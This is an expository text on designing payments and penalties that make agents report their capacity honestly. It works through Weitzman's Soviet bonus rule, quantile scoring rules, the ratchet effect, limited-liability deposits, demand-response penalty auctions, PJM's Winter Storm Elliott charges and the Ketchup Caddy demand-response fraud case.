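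| | Q succeeds | Q fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to Q | 4 + 6 + 1 = 11 | 2 − 6 + 1 = −3 |
| Q's profit | 7 | −5 |
| Payment to N | 6 + 1 = 7 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| N's profit | 1 | 1 |
| Left for the allocator | 20 − 18 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Only Q bears the risk of Q's failure. In the example from Porter and colleagues, by contrast, F had to pay when E failed.

The allocator cannot check Q's odds, but Q gains nothing by inflating them. If Q claims an 80 percent chance, its bonus rises from 1 to 4.6, but it then receives only 2.4 for reporting a success and pays 9.6 for reporting a failure. At its true odds, Q loses 3.6 on average from these payments, which cancels the increase in its bonus. Q loses overall if it lies to win work from a better team. For example, if its true chance were 30 percent, claiming 50 percent would win it the job but lose it 1.4 on average.

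Csóka proves that honesty is a "quasi-dominant equilibrium", slightly weaker than a dominant strategy, if the allocator's own valuation is known. Each agent must also be able to report its luck before anyone else learns something related to it. Two wind farms with the same weather would violate this condition.

The bonuses make the mechanism vulnerable to collusion. Two agents can understate the costs of tasks that are useful only together, and the allocator will then credit each with the whole gain. An alternative version has no bonuses. Agents instead include a profit in their offers, and the allocator chooses the plan with the best worst-case result.

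Suppose an agent is equally likely to do high-quality or medium-quality work, high quality is worth $100 more to the allocator, and the agent wants $200 on average. If the agent asks for a flat $200, the allocator will treat the offer as medium-quality work for $200. If it instead asks for $250 for high quality and $150 for medium, the agent takes on the risk. The allocator is then equally well off either way, so it can trust the offer without having to believe the agent's odds.

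In this version, colluding agents do no better by making separate offers than by bidding openly as a consortium, but the allocator may not pick the best team. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) reports proofs of full efficiency for only two cases: when competition is perfect, and when agents know one another's initial capabilities but the allocator doesn't. For other cases, the paper relies on general experience that first-price auctions work reasonably well with enough competition.

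*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) shows how to guarantee each agent a minimum expected payoff even if all the others collude against it and everyone's initial capabilities are private. These minimums are lower than they could be if the initial capabilities were known. In an example with three agents competing for one good, the minimums add up to 9.5 out of an expected total of about 9.94.

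Q still risks losing 5 for an expected profit of 1. Csóka replies that most real projects consist of many small risks that largely cancel out. Over 100 independent projects like this one, Q would expect to earn 100 and would lose money overall only about one time in twenty. Averaging out the risk helps only an agent that can afford to keep paying through a run of early failures.

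## Asking for a random capacity and paying for the answer

An agent that either completes a task or fails can describe its prospects with one probability, but a factory whose output may fall anywhere between 80 and 120 units can't. The allocator has to say which statistic it wants, as with the wind farm's output. If every level is equally likely, the median is 100 units and the 20 percent quantile is 88, a level the factory has an 80 percent chance of reaching.

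As well as naming the statistic it wants, the allocator has to reward the factory for reporting that statistic accurately, because the factory will give whichever answer pays best.

### The Soviet bonus rule of 1971

Soviet enterprises earned bonuses for meeting and exceeding planners' targets, so managers tried to convince planners that their factories could produce very little. Planners could have dropped the targets and paid for output alone, but then nobody would have known in advance how much each factory would deliver. Knowing this matters most for goods that other factories need as inputs, because a shortage can be a disaster and a surplus is almost worthless.

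Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), analyses a reform that let enterprises choose their own targets. The planners first set a tentative target T and a bonus B for meeting it. The enterprise then reports its own target r, and its planned bonus rises by β for each unit by which r exceeds T. After production, the planners add α for each unit above r or deduct γ for each unit below it. If K is the actual output,

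bonus = B + β × (r − T) + α × (K − r), if K ≥ r,

bonus = B + β × (r − T) − γ × (r − K), if K < r.

The rule works only if α < β < γ. Soviet guidelines set α at least 30 percent below β and γ at least 30 percent above it, so we can use α = 0.7, β = 1 and γ = 1.3. If T and B are both 100, the bonuses are as follows.

| Reported target | Output of 90 | Output of 100 | Output of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
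| 90 | 90 | 97 | 104 |
| 100 | 87 | 100 | 107 |
| 110 | 84 | 97 | 110 |

In each column, the bonus is highest when the target equals the output, so a factory that knows its output in advance earns the largest bonus by reporting it.

### The target that an uncertain factory chooses

Suppose the factory doesn't know its output and is thinking of raising its target by one unit. If it can make the unit, it earns β for a promised unit instead of α for a surplus one, a gain of β − α. If it can't, its planned bonus rises by β but the deduction rises by γ, a loss of γ − β. With F(r) again the probability that output is at most r, the earlier formula for the best report gives

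probability of meeting the target = 1 − F(r) = (γ − β) / (γ − α).

In Weitzman's result, coefficients of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 give a probability of 0.3/0.6, or one half, that the factory meets its report, so a factory whose output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120 reports 100. If the planners raise γ from 1.3 to 2.2, the probability rises to 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, and the factory reports 88.

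The formula depends only on the relative sizes of β − α and γ − β, not on T or B, so the planners can choose the quantile without knowing anything about the factory's output.

However, the incentive to report exactly the right figure is weak. With the first set of coefficients, the factory earns 97 on average if it reports 100 and 96.25 if it reports 110. With coefficients of 0, 1 and 2, the factory still does best by reporting 100, but reporting 110 lowers its average earnings by 2.5 instead of 0.75. These coefficients also expose the factory to more risk.

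### Choosing the coefficients

Weitzman recommends setting β in proportion to the social value of an extra promised unit, α to the social value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly, and γ to the social loss when a promised unit fails to arrive. The factory then chooses the target that is best for society.

Suppose a buyer gains 10 from each promised unit it receives, because it can plan for those units. It gains 7 from a surprise unit, which it has to store or sell cheaply, and loses 22 when a promised unit is missing. These values are in the proportions 1, 0.7 and 2.2, so the factory should report 88. The buyer then gains 952 on average, compared with 925 if the factory reports 100. The shortfall penalty γ should be especially high for raw materials, because a shortage spreads to the factories that use them. Weitzman found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set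 the coefficients.

If the factory can't influence its output, the scale of the coefficients is arbitrary, and the allocator could pay a tenth of these amounts. If effort matters, Weitzman argues that the coefficients should equal the full social values, which can lead to pay that the planners consider unfair. Miller and Murrell, in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, find that efficiency requires one particular bonus function, which also determines how income is distributed among managers. If the planners care about that distribution too, no optimal bonus function exists. Weitzman mentions that Soviet authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to make bonuses more equal. If planners do this systematically, enterprises will anticipate it and their incentives will change.

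### When a higher report also brings more work

Under Weitzman's rule, the report affects only the bonus. But an allocator usually also uses reports to divide work, which gives agents who want the work a reason to overstate their capacity despite the rule.

Suppose each extra unit of report brings the factory work worth a, on top of the bonus. The factory now gains β + a from each unit it promises, so its best report satisfies

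F(r) = (β + a − α) / (γ − α).

With coefficients of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 and a = 0.3, the right side is 0.6/0.6 = 1. The factory reports 120, its highest possible output, and is almost certain to miss the target.

To correct this, the allocator can subtract a from β. It then pays 0.7 instead of 1 for each unit of target. The factory gets the other 0.3 from the work itself and reports 100 again. The allocator could instead leave β at 1 and raise γ to 1.9. The factory would also report 100, but shortfalls would be more expensive for an honest factory.

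Both corrections require the allocator to know a. If it assumes a = 0.3 when the true value is 0.4, the factory reports 106.7 after the first correction. A larger gap between α and γ makes such errors less harmful. With α = 0, γ = 2 and β reduced to 0.7, the factory reports only 102 after the same mistake. But with these settings, a factory that reports 100 and makes 80 faces a deduction of 40 instead of 26, and it may be unable to pay the larger amount.

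Weitzman suggests using the rule for government contracts in which the state covers part of any cost overrun, for example to learn early what an experimental nuclear reactor will cost. The contractor would report a cost instead of an output. If the government also uses the estimates to choose the contractor, the same distortion appears, because a low estimate helps win the contract.

The rule also requires the allocator to observe K. An allocator that assigns exactly r units and sees only deliveries can't pay for surplus capacity, but it can set α = 0. The best report then satisfies

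F(r) = β/γ.

A γ of 2 leads the agent to report its median capacity, and a γ of 5 leads it to report the 20 percent quantile. If the allocator assigns fewer units than the agent reported, it should not pay β for the unassigned units, because deliveries can't show whether the agent could have handled them.

### Scoring rules for quantiles and whole distributions

We can rewrite the Soviet bonus as

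bonus = B − β × T + β × K − charge,

where the charge is (β − α) for each unit by which the report was too low, or (γ − β) for each unit by which it was too high. The factory earns β for every unit it makes, whatever it reported. Its report affects only the charge, which is zero if the report turns out to be exactly right.

Such a charge is a scoring rule, a formula that rates a forecast by comparing it with the outcome. Statisticians call this one the quantile loss or pinball loss. To obtain the quantile with probability level q, the allocator charges q for each unit by which the report was too low and 1 − q for each unit by which it was too high. For the 20 percent quantile, these charges are 0.2 and 0.8. The coefficients 0.7, 1 and 2.2 give charges of 0.3 and 1.2, which are in the same ratio.

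An allocator that needs several quantiles can ask for all of them and add up the charges. Each report affects only its own charge, so the agent still does best by reporting every quantile honestly.

The allocator can also ask for the probability that output will reach a given level. If the factory reports a probability x, it pays (1 − x)² when output reaches the level and x² when it doesn't. Suppose the level is 88, which the factory reaches 80 percent of the time. An honest report costs it

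0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

on average, while a claim of certainty costs 0.2.

Adding up this charge across every possible output level gives a score for the whole distribution, called the continuous ranked probability score. If every level from 80 to 120 is equally likely, the factory's average charge is about 6.7 when it reports that distribution honestly, 10 when it reports 100 as certain, and 15 when it shifts the whole distribution up by 20 units.

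A full distribution lets the allocator choose a quantile later, once it knows how costly a shortage will be, but it is harder to produce. A small supplier may have a rough idea of its median output but no basis for estimating the whole distribution, so its answer may be sincere but inaccurate.

### Why the allocator can't simply add up the reports

Suppose ten factories each have output between 80 and 120, independently of one another, and each honestly reports its 20 percent quantile of 88. The reports add up to 880, but total output averages 1,000. On a typical day, two factories produce less than they reported, and the other eight more than make up for it. The total falls below 880 about once in 3,600 days. An allocator that wants a total the factories will reach 80 percent of the time can plan for about 969, which is 89 units more than the sum of the reports.

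If the factories' outputs always rise and fall together, the sum is correct. When one factory makes 88, they all do, and the total falls below 880 on one day in five. If the outputs are only partly correlated, the answer depends on how strong the correlation is. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the factories together make at least roughly 928 on 80 percent of days. The allocator can't learn this correlation from each factory's report about its own output, so it has to estimate it from past output.

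Sums of honest reports can also be too high. Suppose each of ten plants independently makes 100 units on 60 percent of days and nothing on the rest. If each plant reports its median output, which is 100, the reports add up to 1,000. Their total output averages 600 and reaches 1,000 on only 0.6 percent of days.

Only averages can always be added, whether or not the outputs are correlated. To get each plant to report its true average, the allocator can charge it the square of the difference between its report and its output. Each of the ten plants would then report 60, which gives an average total of 600. The allocator still needs other information to judge how often the total will fall far below that.

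Adding agents' outputs together makes sense only if one agent's surplus can replace another's shortfall. Ten factories that make the same part may be able to cover for each other, but a radio cell with spare energy can't serve users outside its range. If surpluses can cover shortfalls, a missing unit from one factory also matters less to the allocator. An allocator that sets γ as if every missing unit caused a shortage will get reports that are too low.

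### Cautious agents and extra effort

A risk-averse factory chooses a lower target than Weitzman's formula gives. If the planners don't know how cautious it is, they can conclude only that it will meet its target with a probability of at least (γ − β)/(γ − α). If the factory with coefficients of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 cares only about its average bonus in the worst half of outcomes, it considers only outputs between 80 and 100. It therefore reports 90, a target it meets 75 percent of the time. From a single report, the planners can't tell whether a factory is cautious or has a lower capacity.

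Effort can have the opposite effect. Suppose γ is 2.2, but the factory can make up missing units at a cost of 1.3 each, for example by working overtime, and does so whenever its usual output falls short. Weitzman shows that the factory then chooses its target as if γ were 1.3. It reports 100 instead of 88, and it always delivers at least 100. The report is no longer the quantile the planners asked for, but they can rely on it more.

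This works as long as the extra units cost more than β. If overtime costs only 0.9 per unit, each unit added to the target earns the factory 0.1, so it keeps raising the target until overtime becomes more expensive.

A low α can also discourage production. If an ordinary unit costs 0.8 to make, the factory earns 0.2 on it if it promised the unit and loses 0.1 if it didn't. So it will stop at its target even on days when it could make more, and the planners will never see its full capacity.

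### How good results raise later targets

Planners often base next year's target on this year's results, which gives a factory a reason to hide how much it can produce. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) study this ratchet effect in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, using a model with two periods and two kinds of firm, one more productive than the other. The planner sees a firm's output but not its productivity, and can't commit in the first period to the terms of the second.

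For example, with the type of cost function they use, making y units could cost a weak factory y²/20 and a strong one y²/40. The planner pays 10 per unit and charges each factory a fixed 500. The weak factory makes 100 units and breaks even. The strong factory makes 200, earns 2,000, spends 1,000 on production and keeps 500 after the fixed charge.

The planner now knows that the factory is strong and raises next year's fixed charge to 1,000, which leaves it with nothing. If the strong factory had made only 100 units in the first year, it would have earned

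1,000 − 250 − 500 = 250.

It would also have kept the easy terms and earned 500 in the second year, for a total of 750 instead of 500. So it does better to hide its strength unless it values money next year less than half as much as money this year.

The planner can make hiding more expensive by paying a higher rate in the first year. At a rate of about 14.2, the strong factory loses just over 500 that year if it makes only the weak factory's output, so it no longer gains by hiding. But the strong factory then makes 284 units, the last of which cost over 14 each. If a unit is worth only 10 to the planner, this is an expensive way to learn the factory's type. Freixas and colleagues show that the planner may do better to let some or all strong factories hide. It may even be best to set first-year terms that only strong factories accept, although the planner would want both kinds to operate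 if there were only one year.

If the planner could commit to the same terms for both years, the problem in the example would disappear. The strong factory would earn 1,000 by producing at full strength and only 750 by hiding its strength in the first year. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner is always at least as well off if it can commit, but that planners rarely do. A successor may not feel bound by the promise, and a plan that covers every contingency is hard to write.

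This weakens a more favorable result about the new Soviet rule. According to Freixas and colleagues, Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Design of Incentive Schemes and the New Soviet Incentive Model* that letting targets change is generally better than fixing them, even with a ratchet effect, but he assumed that the planner commits to the revision procedure in advance. Freixas and colleagues also doubt that the new rule adds much when output has a fixed value and an early announcement has no use. In that case, with two kinds of firm and a single period, the best version of the new rule is no better than the best version of the old one, in which the planners set the target.

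In Weitzman's formula, the ratchet's effect depends on whether planners base later targets on the report or on output. If they use the report, each unit reported has a future cost, which acts like a reduction in β. With coefficients of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, a future cost of 0.3 per unit lowers the report from 100 to 80. If they use output, the factory has no reason to change its report as long as it can't control its output. But if it can, a future cost of 0.3 per unit reduces its gain from each unit above the target from 0.7 to 0.4, so it may hold back production. Weitzman expected the 1971 reform to weaken the ratchet without removing it, because planners were supposed to fix the targets and coefficients for five years at a time.

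### How the rule worked in practice

The evidence is thin and mostly anecdotal. Weitzman knew of scattered reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding or applying the rule. Planners also seemed unsure how strictly to enforce it after unforeseen events.

Kushnirsky (1982), a researcher who spent almost 14 years at an institute of Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, gives a less favorable account in *Soviet Planning*. He says the lower bonus rate for output above the target began with the 1965 reform, and reports that enterprises responded by setting "even lower targets". One reason he gives is that the authorities punished managers who missed their targets. In Weitzman's formula, this has the same effect as a higher γ. If the punishment is as bad for the manager as losing another 0.9 per missing unit, the factory with coefficients of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 reports 88 instead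 of 100.

The other reason is that enterprises could make up for the lower rate by exceeding a low target by a wider margin. This conflicts with Weitzman's formula if the tentative target is fixed, because a factory that makes 110 units earns 107 if it reports a target of 100 and only 104 if it reports 90. But a factory may be able to bargain over the tentative target. If it persuades the planners to lower T from 100 to 90 and leave B unchanged, its bonus rises by 10 whatever it produces. The rule therefore rewards honesty only after the planners have set T, and the factory can still gain by understating its capacity before then.

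Managers could also avoid the penalties. Kushnirsky counts about 30 special bonus funds that they could use to make up for losses elsewhere. The main bonus depended on several indicators, so an enterprise could offset failure on one with success on another.

The official terms did not always meet Weitzman's condition either. *Translations on USSR Economic Affairs* (1977), from the US government translation service JPRS, includes a Soviet statute on "counterplans", in which enterprises promised more than the five-year plan required. For 1978 to 1980, the statute doubled the usual bonus rate for the extra promised output. For output beyond the promise, it paid at least 30 percent less than the usual rate. If an enterprise missed its counterplan but met the five-year plan, it lost bonus at the same doubled rate.

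If the usual rate is 1, this means β and γ are both 2 and α is at most 0.7, so the formula gives a zero probability of meeting the target. A factory with a five-year target of 80 could promise 120 and earn 2 for each unit it made above 80, whether or not it kept its promise. On these terms alone, we would expect enterprises to promise too much. If they promised too little, as Kushnirsky says they did under the earlier rule, then punishment, bargaining or the fear of higher future targets must have outweighed the bonus. The statute also required ministries to review counterplans before approving them, which would have stopped some excessive promises.

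Gosplan used more than bonuses to learn what enterprises could do. In the late 1960s it began studying how demanding their plans should be. Some of Kushnirsky's colleagues tried to build a single index of how demanding a plan was, and others inspected the production capacity of representative enterprises. The index came to nothing after more than ten years of work, and he judged the inspections at least more successful.

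## Setting penalties that agents can pay

A fine deters an agent only up to the amount the allocator can collect. Small suppliers may have little cash, and the owners of a company can often let it go bankrupt and keep what it has already paid them. This limited liability can stop a fine from producing honest reports.

### How a cap on fines changes the best claim

Suppose again that an agent's capacity is uniform between 0 and 10. The allocator pays it 4 for each unit assigned and fines it 10 for each unit of shortfall, and the agent has no other income from the work. The formula for the best report gives F(r) = 4/10, so the agent claims 4. It receives 16 and falls short by 0.8 units on average, so its expected fine is 8 and its expected profit is 16 − 8 = 8.

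Now suppose that its fines can't exceed 10 in total. Once the agent is one unit short, any further shortfall costs it nothing. If it claims 10, it receives 40. Nine times out of ten it is at least one unit short and pays the full 10, and otherwise it pays 5 on average. It therefore expects

40 − 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 30.5.

Each additional unit claimed between 1 and 10 brings in 4 and raises the expected fine by only 1. Beyond 11 units the fine stops rising, so a claim of 100 would earn the agent 390. Raising the penalty rate hardly helps. If the allocator charges 100 per missing unit instead of 10, the expected profit from a claim of 10 drops only to 30.05, because the agent reaches the cap sooner but still pays no more than 10.

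The same problem affects tasks that may fail. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, agent B lost 10 on average by claiming a 90 percent chance of success when its true chance was 60 percent, because it owed 60 after a failure. If B cannot pay anything after a failure, the same lie earns it an average of 0.6 × 40 − 10 = 14.

### Deposits, withheld pay and limits on claims

The allocator can hold back the agent's pay until delivery and deduct any fines from it. A larger claim then puts more pay at risk. If the agent also has 10 in cash that the allocator can take, its best claim is about 5.3, and even an agent with no cash claims only 6.25. This prevents unlimited claims, but some overstating remains. Withholding pay also forces honest agents to finance their work until they are paid, which is hard for a manufacturer that has to buy materials first.

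To bring the claim back to 4, the allocator must be able to collect 40, the fine for claiming 4 units and delivering none. Withheld pay covers 16, and a deposit can cover the other 24, which is 6 per unit claimed. If the agent borrows the deposit at 10 percent, each unit claimed costs it 0.6, and it claims 3.4 instead of 4. A rival that can borrow at 1 percent claims 3.94. Deposits therefore shift work towards agents who can borrow cheaply, and they may not be the best at the work.

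An allocator that doesn't want to ask for deposits can refuse any claim whose worst possible fine the agent couldn't pay. If the agent has 10 in cash and 4 per unit in withheld pay, and the worst fine is 10 per unit, it can cover a claim of r units only if 10 + 4r is at least 10r. It can therefore claim at most about 1.7 units, and more than half of the work it would otherwise have claimed goes to someone else. The allocator also has to make sure the agent will still have the cash when the fine is due.

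| Terms | Agent's claim | Agent's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Fines collected in full | 4 | 8 |
| Fines capped at 10, claims of up to 10 allowed | 10 | 30.5 |
| Pay withheld, 10 in cash | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| Pay withheld, deposit of 6 per unit at a cost of 10 percent | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Pay withheld, claims limited to what 10 in cash can cover | 1.7 | 5.3 |

### Deterring false claims without losing honest agents

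Suppose a seller is paid 100 a year to stand by for an emergency, which occurs one year in ten. A seller with nothing to deliver expects to profit unless the fine for failing in an emergency is at least 1,000. With that fine, an honest seller that fails in one emergency out of five expects to pay 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 a year, so it will take part if its other costs are below 80. In general, the smallest fine that deters empty promises costs an honest seller, on average, a share of its pay equal to its probability of failing in an emergency.

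Deterrence costs reliable sellers little on average, but the fine comes all at once and equals ten years' pay. If the allocator can collect at most 150, an empty promise still earns 100 − 15 = 85 a year on average.

The allocator could also compensate honest agents for the fines they can expect. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) proposes this for electricity users who report their demand. The exact compensation depends on each user's true demand, which is private, so the paper uses the average demand of all users instead. Truthful users then expect to pay about nothing overall, as long as their demand is close to the average.

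In the uniform example, a refund of 8 would cover the honest agent's expected fine. Its best claim would stay at 4, because the refund doesn't depend on the claim. But an agent with no capacity could claim a capacity of 0 and collect 8, so the allocator would have to restrict the refund to agents that have shown they can do some work.

### Letting agents say what penalty they would accept

A single penalty for all agents is too high for some honest agents and too low to separate reliable agents from unreliable ones. *Incentivizing Reliability in Demand-Side Response* (Ma, Robu and colleagues, 2016) sets a separate penalty for each agent. The paper is about demand response, in which electricity users cut their consumption when the grid operator asks. The operator wants to reach a target total reduction with at least a given probability while asking as few users as possible to prepare.

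Each agent privately knows three things: the cost c of preparing, the probability p that it will be able to cut its consumption once it has prepared, and the cost v of making the cut. The operator sees only whether the cut happens. It pays a fixed reward R if it does and charges a penalty t if it doesn't. An agent that prepares expects

p × (R − v) − (1 − p) × t − c.

This is zero at the highest penalty the agent would accept, which is

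z = (p × (R − v) − c) / (1 − p).

Reliable agents can accept high penalties because they rarely incur them. The operator calculates z from each agent's report, then selects agents from the highest z down until the group is reliable enough. Each selected agent's penalty is the lowest z at which it would still have been selected. This penalty depends only on the other agents' reports.

In an example from Ma and colleagues, the operator needs one unit with at least 75 percent probability and pays a reward of 6. Both costs are 1 for every agent.

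| Agent | Probability of being able to respond | Highest acceptable penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5 |

Agent 1 is reliable enough on its own. Without it, the operator would need both of the other agents. The operator would therefore still have selected agent 1 with a z of 5, so its penalty is 5. Its expected profit is 4.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 3. If agent 3 exaggerates its reliability enough to rank first, it takes agent 1's place, but its penalty is 35 and its expected profit is 3 − 14 − 1 = −12.

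Ma and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy and that honest agents never expect to lose money. The operator also reaches its target if there are enough agents and the reward is high enough. These results assume that agents can pay their penalties. If agent 3 can lose at most 3, the same exaggeration earns it 3 − 1.2 − 1 = 0.8. The agents that gain from lying are those with less money than their own z, so an operator using this rule would still want a deposit.

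In a simpler version, the operator asks each agent only for the highest penalty it would accept. The operator can infer from a bid b that the agent's probability of responding is at least b/(b + R). For the three agents this gives 0.85, 0.58 and 0.45, slightly below the true values because the formula ignores their costs. If the operator required 90 percent reliability, it would select more agents than it needs, because agent 1 can reach 90 percent alone but the operator can infer only 85 percent from its bid.

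In simulations with 500 agents and a target of 100 units, both versions selected nearly as few agents as an operator that knew every agent's reliability. The simpler version needed about ten more agents than the full one and typically cost 5 to 10 percent more. Ma and colleagues also compared the full version with a spot auction, in which the operator buys reductions only when it needs them. The operator has to promise a huge price on the rare occasions when too few agents can respond, because otherwise too few would prepare for the auction. The auction's cost was higher on average and varied far more.

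The model's weakest assumption is that agents fail independently. If agents 2 and 3 fail independently, at least one of them responds 88 percent of the time. But if the same cold spell disables both, so that agent 3 can respond only when agent 2 can, that falls to 70 percent and the operator misses its target.

In *Generalizing Demand Response Through Reward Bidding*, Ma, Parkes and Robu later relax the assumption that agents know their costs. *Contract Design for Energy Demand Response* finds that when penalties take a natural form, high bids tend to come from unreliable agents, so an operator that picks low bids also gets a more reliable group. A user can also exaggerate a reduction by overstating its baseline, the amount it would otherwise have consumed. In *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets*, Satchidanandan, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2022) ask each user to report a probability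 distribution of this baseline a day ahead, and the baseline itself when the operator calls on the user. Their rule combines a VCG payment with a penalty for deviations from the first report.

### What PJM charged after a winter storm

PJM, the grid operator in the eastern United States, buys capacity in auctions designed to take place three years ahead. Power plants that sell capacity receive weekly payments during the delivery year and must be available when PJM declares an emergency. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2023), PJM charges a plant that falls short in a five-minute interval

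missing megawatts × yearly net cost of new entry / (30 × 12).

The net cost of new entry is roughly what a new plant would need to earn per megawatt each year from the capacity market to cover its costs. A plant that is absent for 30 hours of emergencies pays this full amount for each missing megawatt. The charges for one year can't exceed one and a half times this amount.

Winter Storm Elliott severely tested the rule on 23 and 24 December 2022. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) estimates that about 47,000 megawatts of capacity were unavailable at the morning peak on 24 December. This figure covers plants that broke down, ran below full output or started late, and pumped-storage plants that could not refill their reservoirs. The shortfall that counted towards charges peaked at about 35,900 megawatts. It was smaller partly because PJM expected plants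 to deliver only the share of their promised capacity that the grid needed, which averaged 82 percent during the storm.

PJM assessed $1,799,604,549 in charges on roughly 750 plants and other resources for 277 intervals, or about 23 hours. The charges equaled 83 percent of what those resources earned from the capacity auctions for the whole year. None of the resources reached the yearly cap.

At the rate for most of the region, a plant that delivered nothing throughout the storm owed about $57,000 per megawatt, or about $2,500 per hour of emergency. Auction revenue for the year was very roughly $25,000 per megawatt. A seller with no real capacity could therefore have expected to profit, even after paying every charge, if it anticipated fewer than about ten hours of emergency a year.

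Many sellers could not pay quickly. PJM's existing rules required payment in three monthly bills, and PJM told FERC there was a "high likelihood" of defaults. An owner that defaulted might stop honouring its promises for the rest of the year or close its plant early, leaving PJM with even less capacity. FERC therefore let sellers spread the charges over nine bills, with interest.

Fifteen complaints followed. Among other things, plant owners argued that PJM had misjudged demand and had charged plants it never called on. PJM (2023) replied that any flaws in its own preparations would not excuse the plants. The dispute ended in a settlement, which FERC approved in December 2023. According to FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement* (2023), the settlement cut the charges by 31.7 percent, but a seller that failed to pay the reduced amount would owe the original amount. PJM's *Performance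 Assessment Interval Settlement Implementation* (2024) lists a further reduction of $11.9 million for specific parties. PA Environment Daily's *FERC Approves PJM $1.25 Billion Winter Storm Elliot Settlement* (2023) reported that PJM estimated the new total at $1.25 billion. The settlement left out bankruptcy cases that had already begun, including those of Lincoln Power, EFS Parlin and Heritage Power, according to Utility Dive.

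The reduction lowered the bonuses of plants that had performed well, because PJM funds those bonuses from the charges. It may also make future charges less effective at deterring overstatement. If the agent in the uniform example expects a settlement to reduce every fine of 10 to 6.83, it claims 5.9 units instead of 4.

PJM lets some utilities that supply their own capacity cover penalties with extra capacity instead of money. A utility that was 100 megawatts short in all 277 intervals could commit about 38.5 extra megawatts the following year instead of paying $6.9 million. This helps a utility that lacks cash but has capacity to spare.

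### Bad luck, poor maintenance and false claims

The storm's effect on gas supplies was largely bad luck. PJM reports that the best estimate beforehand was that the northeast would lose 5 to 8 percent of its daily gas production, and it actually lost about 30 percent. But plant owners had some control over how much this hurt them. Fuel problems shut down 33.9 percent of gas capacity without firm supply contracts, 13.8 percent of capacity with firm contracts, and 5.6 percent of capacity that could switch to another fuel.

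Poor maintenance is harder to identify. Of the units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5 percent broke down. Before the winter, 99 percent of owners had confirmed completing a cold-weather checklist, so PJM learned almost nothing from these confirmations. The breakdowns don't prove neglect either, because units that seldom run may just be older.

PJM could also check for overstated capacity almost directly, because it had asked owners for the lowest temperature at which each unit could run reliably. Seventeen units, totaling 3,113 megawatts, had freeze-related failures at temperatures more than 20°F above their stated limits. PJM suspects that their owners overestimated the units or gave unrealistic limits. A failure only a few degrees above the limit is weaker evidence of overstatement, since these estimates always have some error.

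Other owners may have estimated their capacity correctly at first but failed to update their estimates. On 23 December, only 37 of 578 gas-fired units told PJM that they would need more notice than usual to start. PJM had little or no warning of 92 percent of failures. A plant that keeps reporting normal availability after losing its fuel is overstating its capacity, even though the loss of fuel was bad luck.

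PJM charges the same penalty in all these cases. It excuses a plant only if the plant was on an approved planned outage or if PJM did not need it to run. This is harsh on unlucky owners, but PJM does not verify the causes that owners report for their outages. If it excused bad luck, many more owners would report it. An allocator can reasonably charge every shortfall at the same rate and punish more heavily only when it can prove that the seller knew its claim was false.

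### Changes to PJM's rules since the storm

In July 2023 FERC accepted a narrower definition of the emergencies that trigger charges. Fewer emergency hours at the same hourly rate mean a lower expected charge, which reduces the risk for honest sellers but also for those selling capacity that doesn't exist.

PJM has also changed how much capacity it lets a plant sell. It already adjusted plants' rated output for breakdowns, but it assumed that shortages would coincide with peak demand, usually in summer. Since the 2025/26 delivery year, it has based the limit on a statistical estimate of how much each type of plant contributes when shortages are likely, adjusted for the individual plant's record. Suppose a 100-megawatt plant works on 95 percent of all days but only 65 percent of extremely cold ones. It could sell about 95 megawatts under an annual average, but only about 65 under the new method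 if shortages occur mainly in extreme cold.

This limits claims without requiring anyone to pay cash, and it accounts for plants that fail together. But it relies on past data, so an owner who has just protected a plant against frost may have to wait for full credit.

PJM supplements charges with other measures in bad weather. During Winter Storm Fern, it scheduled gas plants in advance. This reduces the risk that a plant can't start, but customers may pay for power they turn out not to need. The utility Monongahela Power has challenged the practice and wants to recover $145 million, according to Howland's *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’* (2026).

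Howland's *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes* (2026) reports that the utility company Exelon asked FERC in November 2026 to order PJM to hold "prompt" auctions. These take place shortly before the delivery year, when sellers know much more about what they can deliver. But a company deciding whether to build a plant would no longer learn its capacity price years in advance.

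Driving sellers away would be risky for PJM, because its July 2026 auction hit the price cap and its reserve shortfall grew, according to Howland's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026). These results don't show that penalties were too high, since a price cap can also discourage new supply.

### Selling demand reductions that did not exist

Better statistics on power plants don't help against a seller that has no contracts with the customers it registers. Ketchup Caddy, the company that sold fictitious power reductions to MISO, used a program to collect customer data from the website of Ameren, a power company. It then searched the data for hours when a customer's consumption dropped, and presented these drops as evidence of what the customer could do in an emergency. MISO rejected customers that another company had already registered, but it approved many others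 because its checks couldn't detect the missing contracts.

Philip Mango, one of the two owners, testified that there was no way to get customers to agree to "take zero percent and us to take 100 percent." FERC found that Mango knew the customers would not respond if MISO called on them. His knowledge distinguishes the case from bad luck or poor maintenance, and FERC established it from testimony and company records, without needing a failed delivery.

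The company had posted a letter of credit for about $228,000 to sell up to 400 megawatts. This was less than a quarter of the $1.03 million that the two owners received, so the scheme would have been profitable even if the company had lost it. One owner returned his share in a settlement. In December 2024 FERC ordered the other, Mango, to return $506,502 plus interest and pay a $1.5 million penalty, and it fined the company $25 million. The company had regularly transferred its revenue to the owners' personal accounts, so there may be little left to collect.

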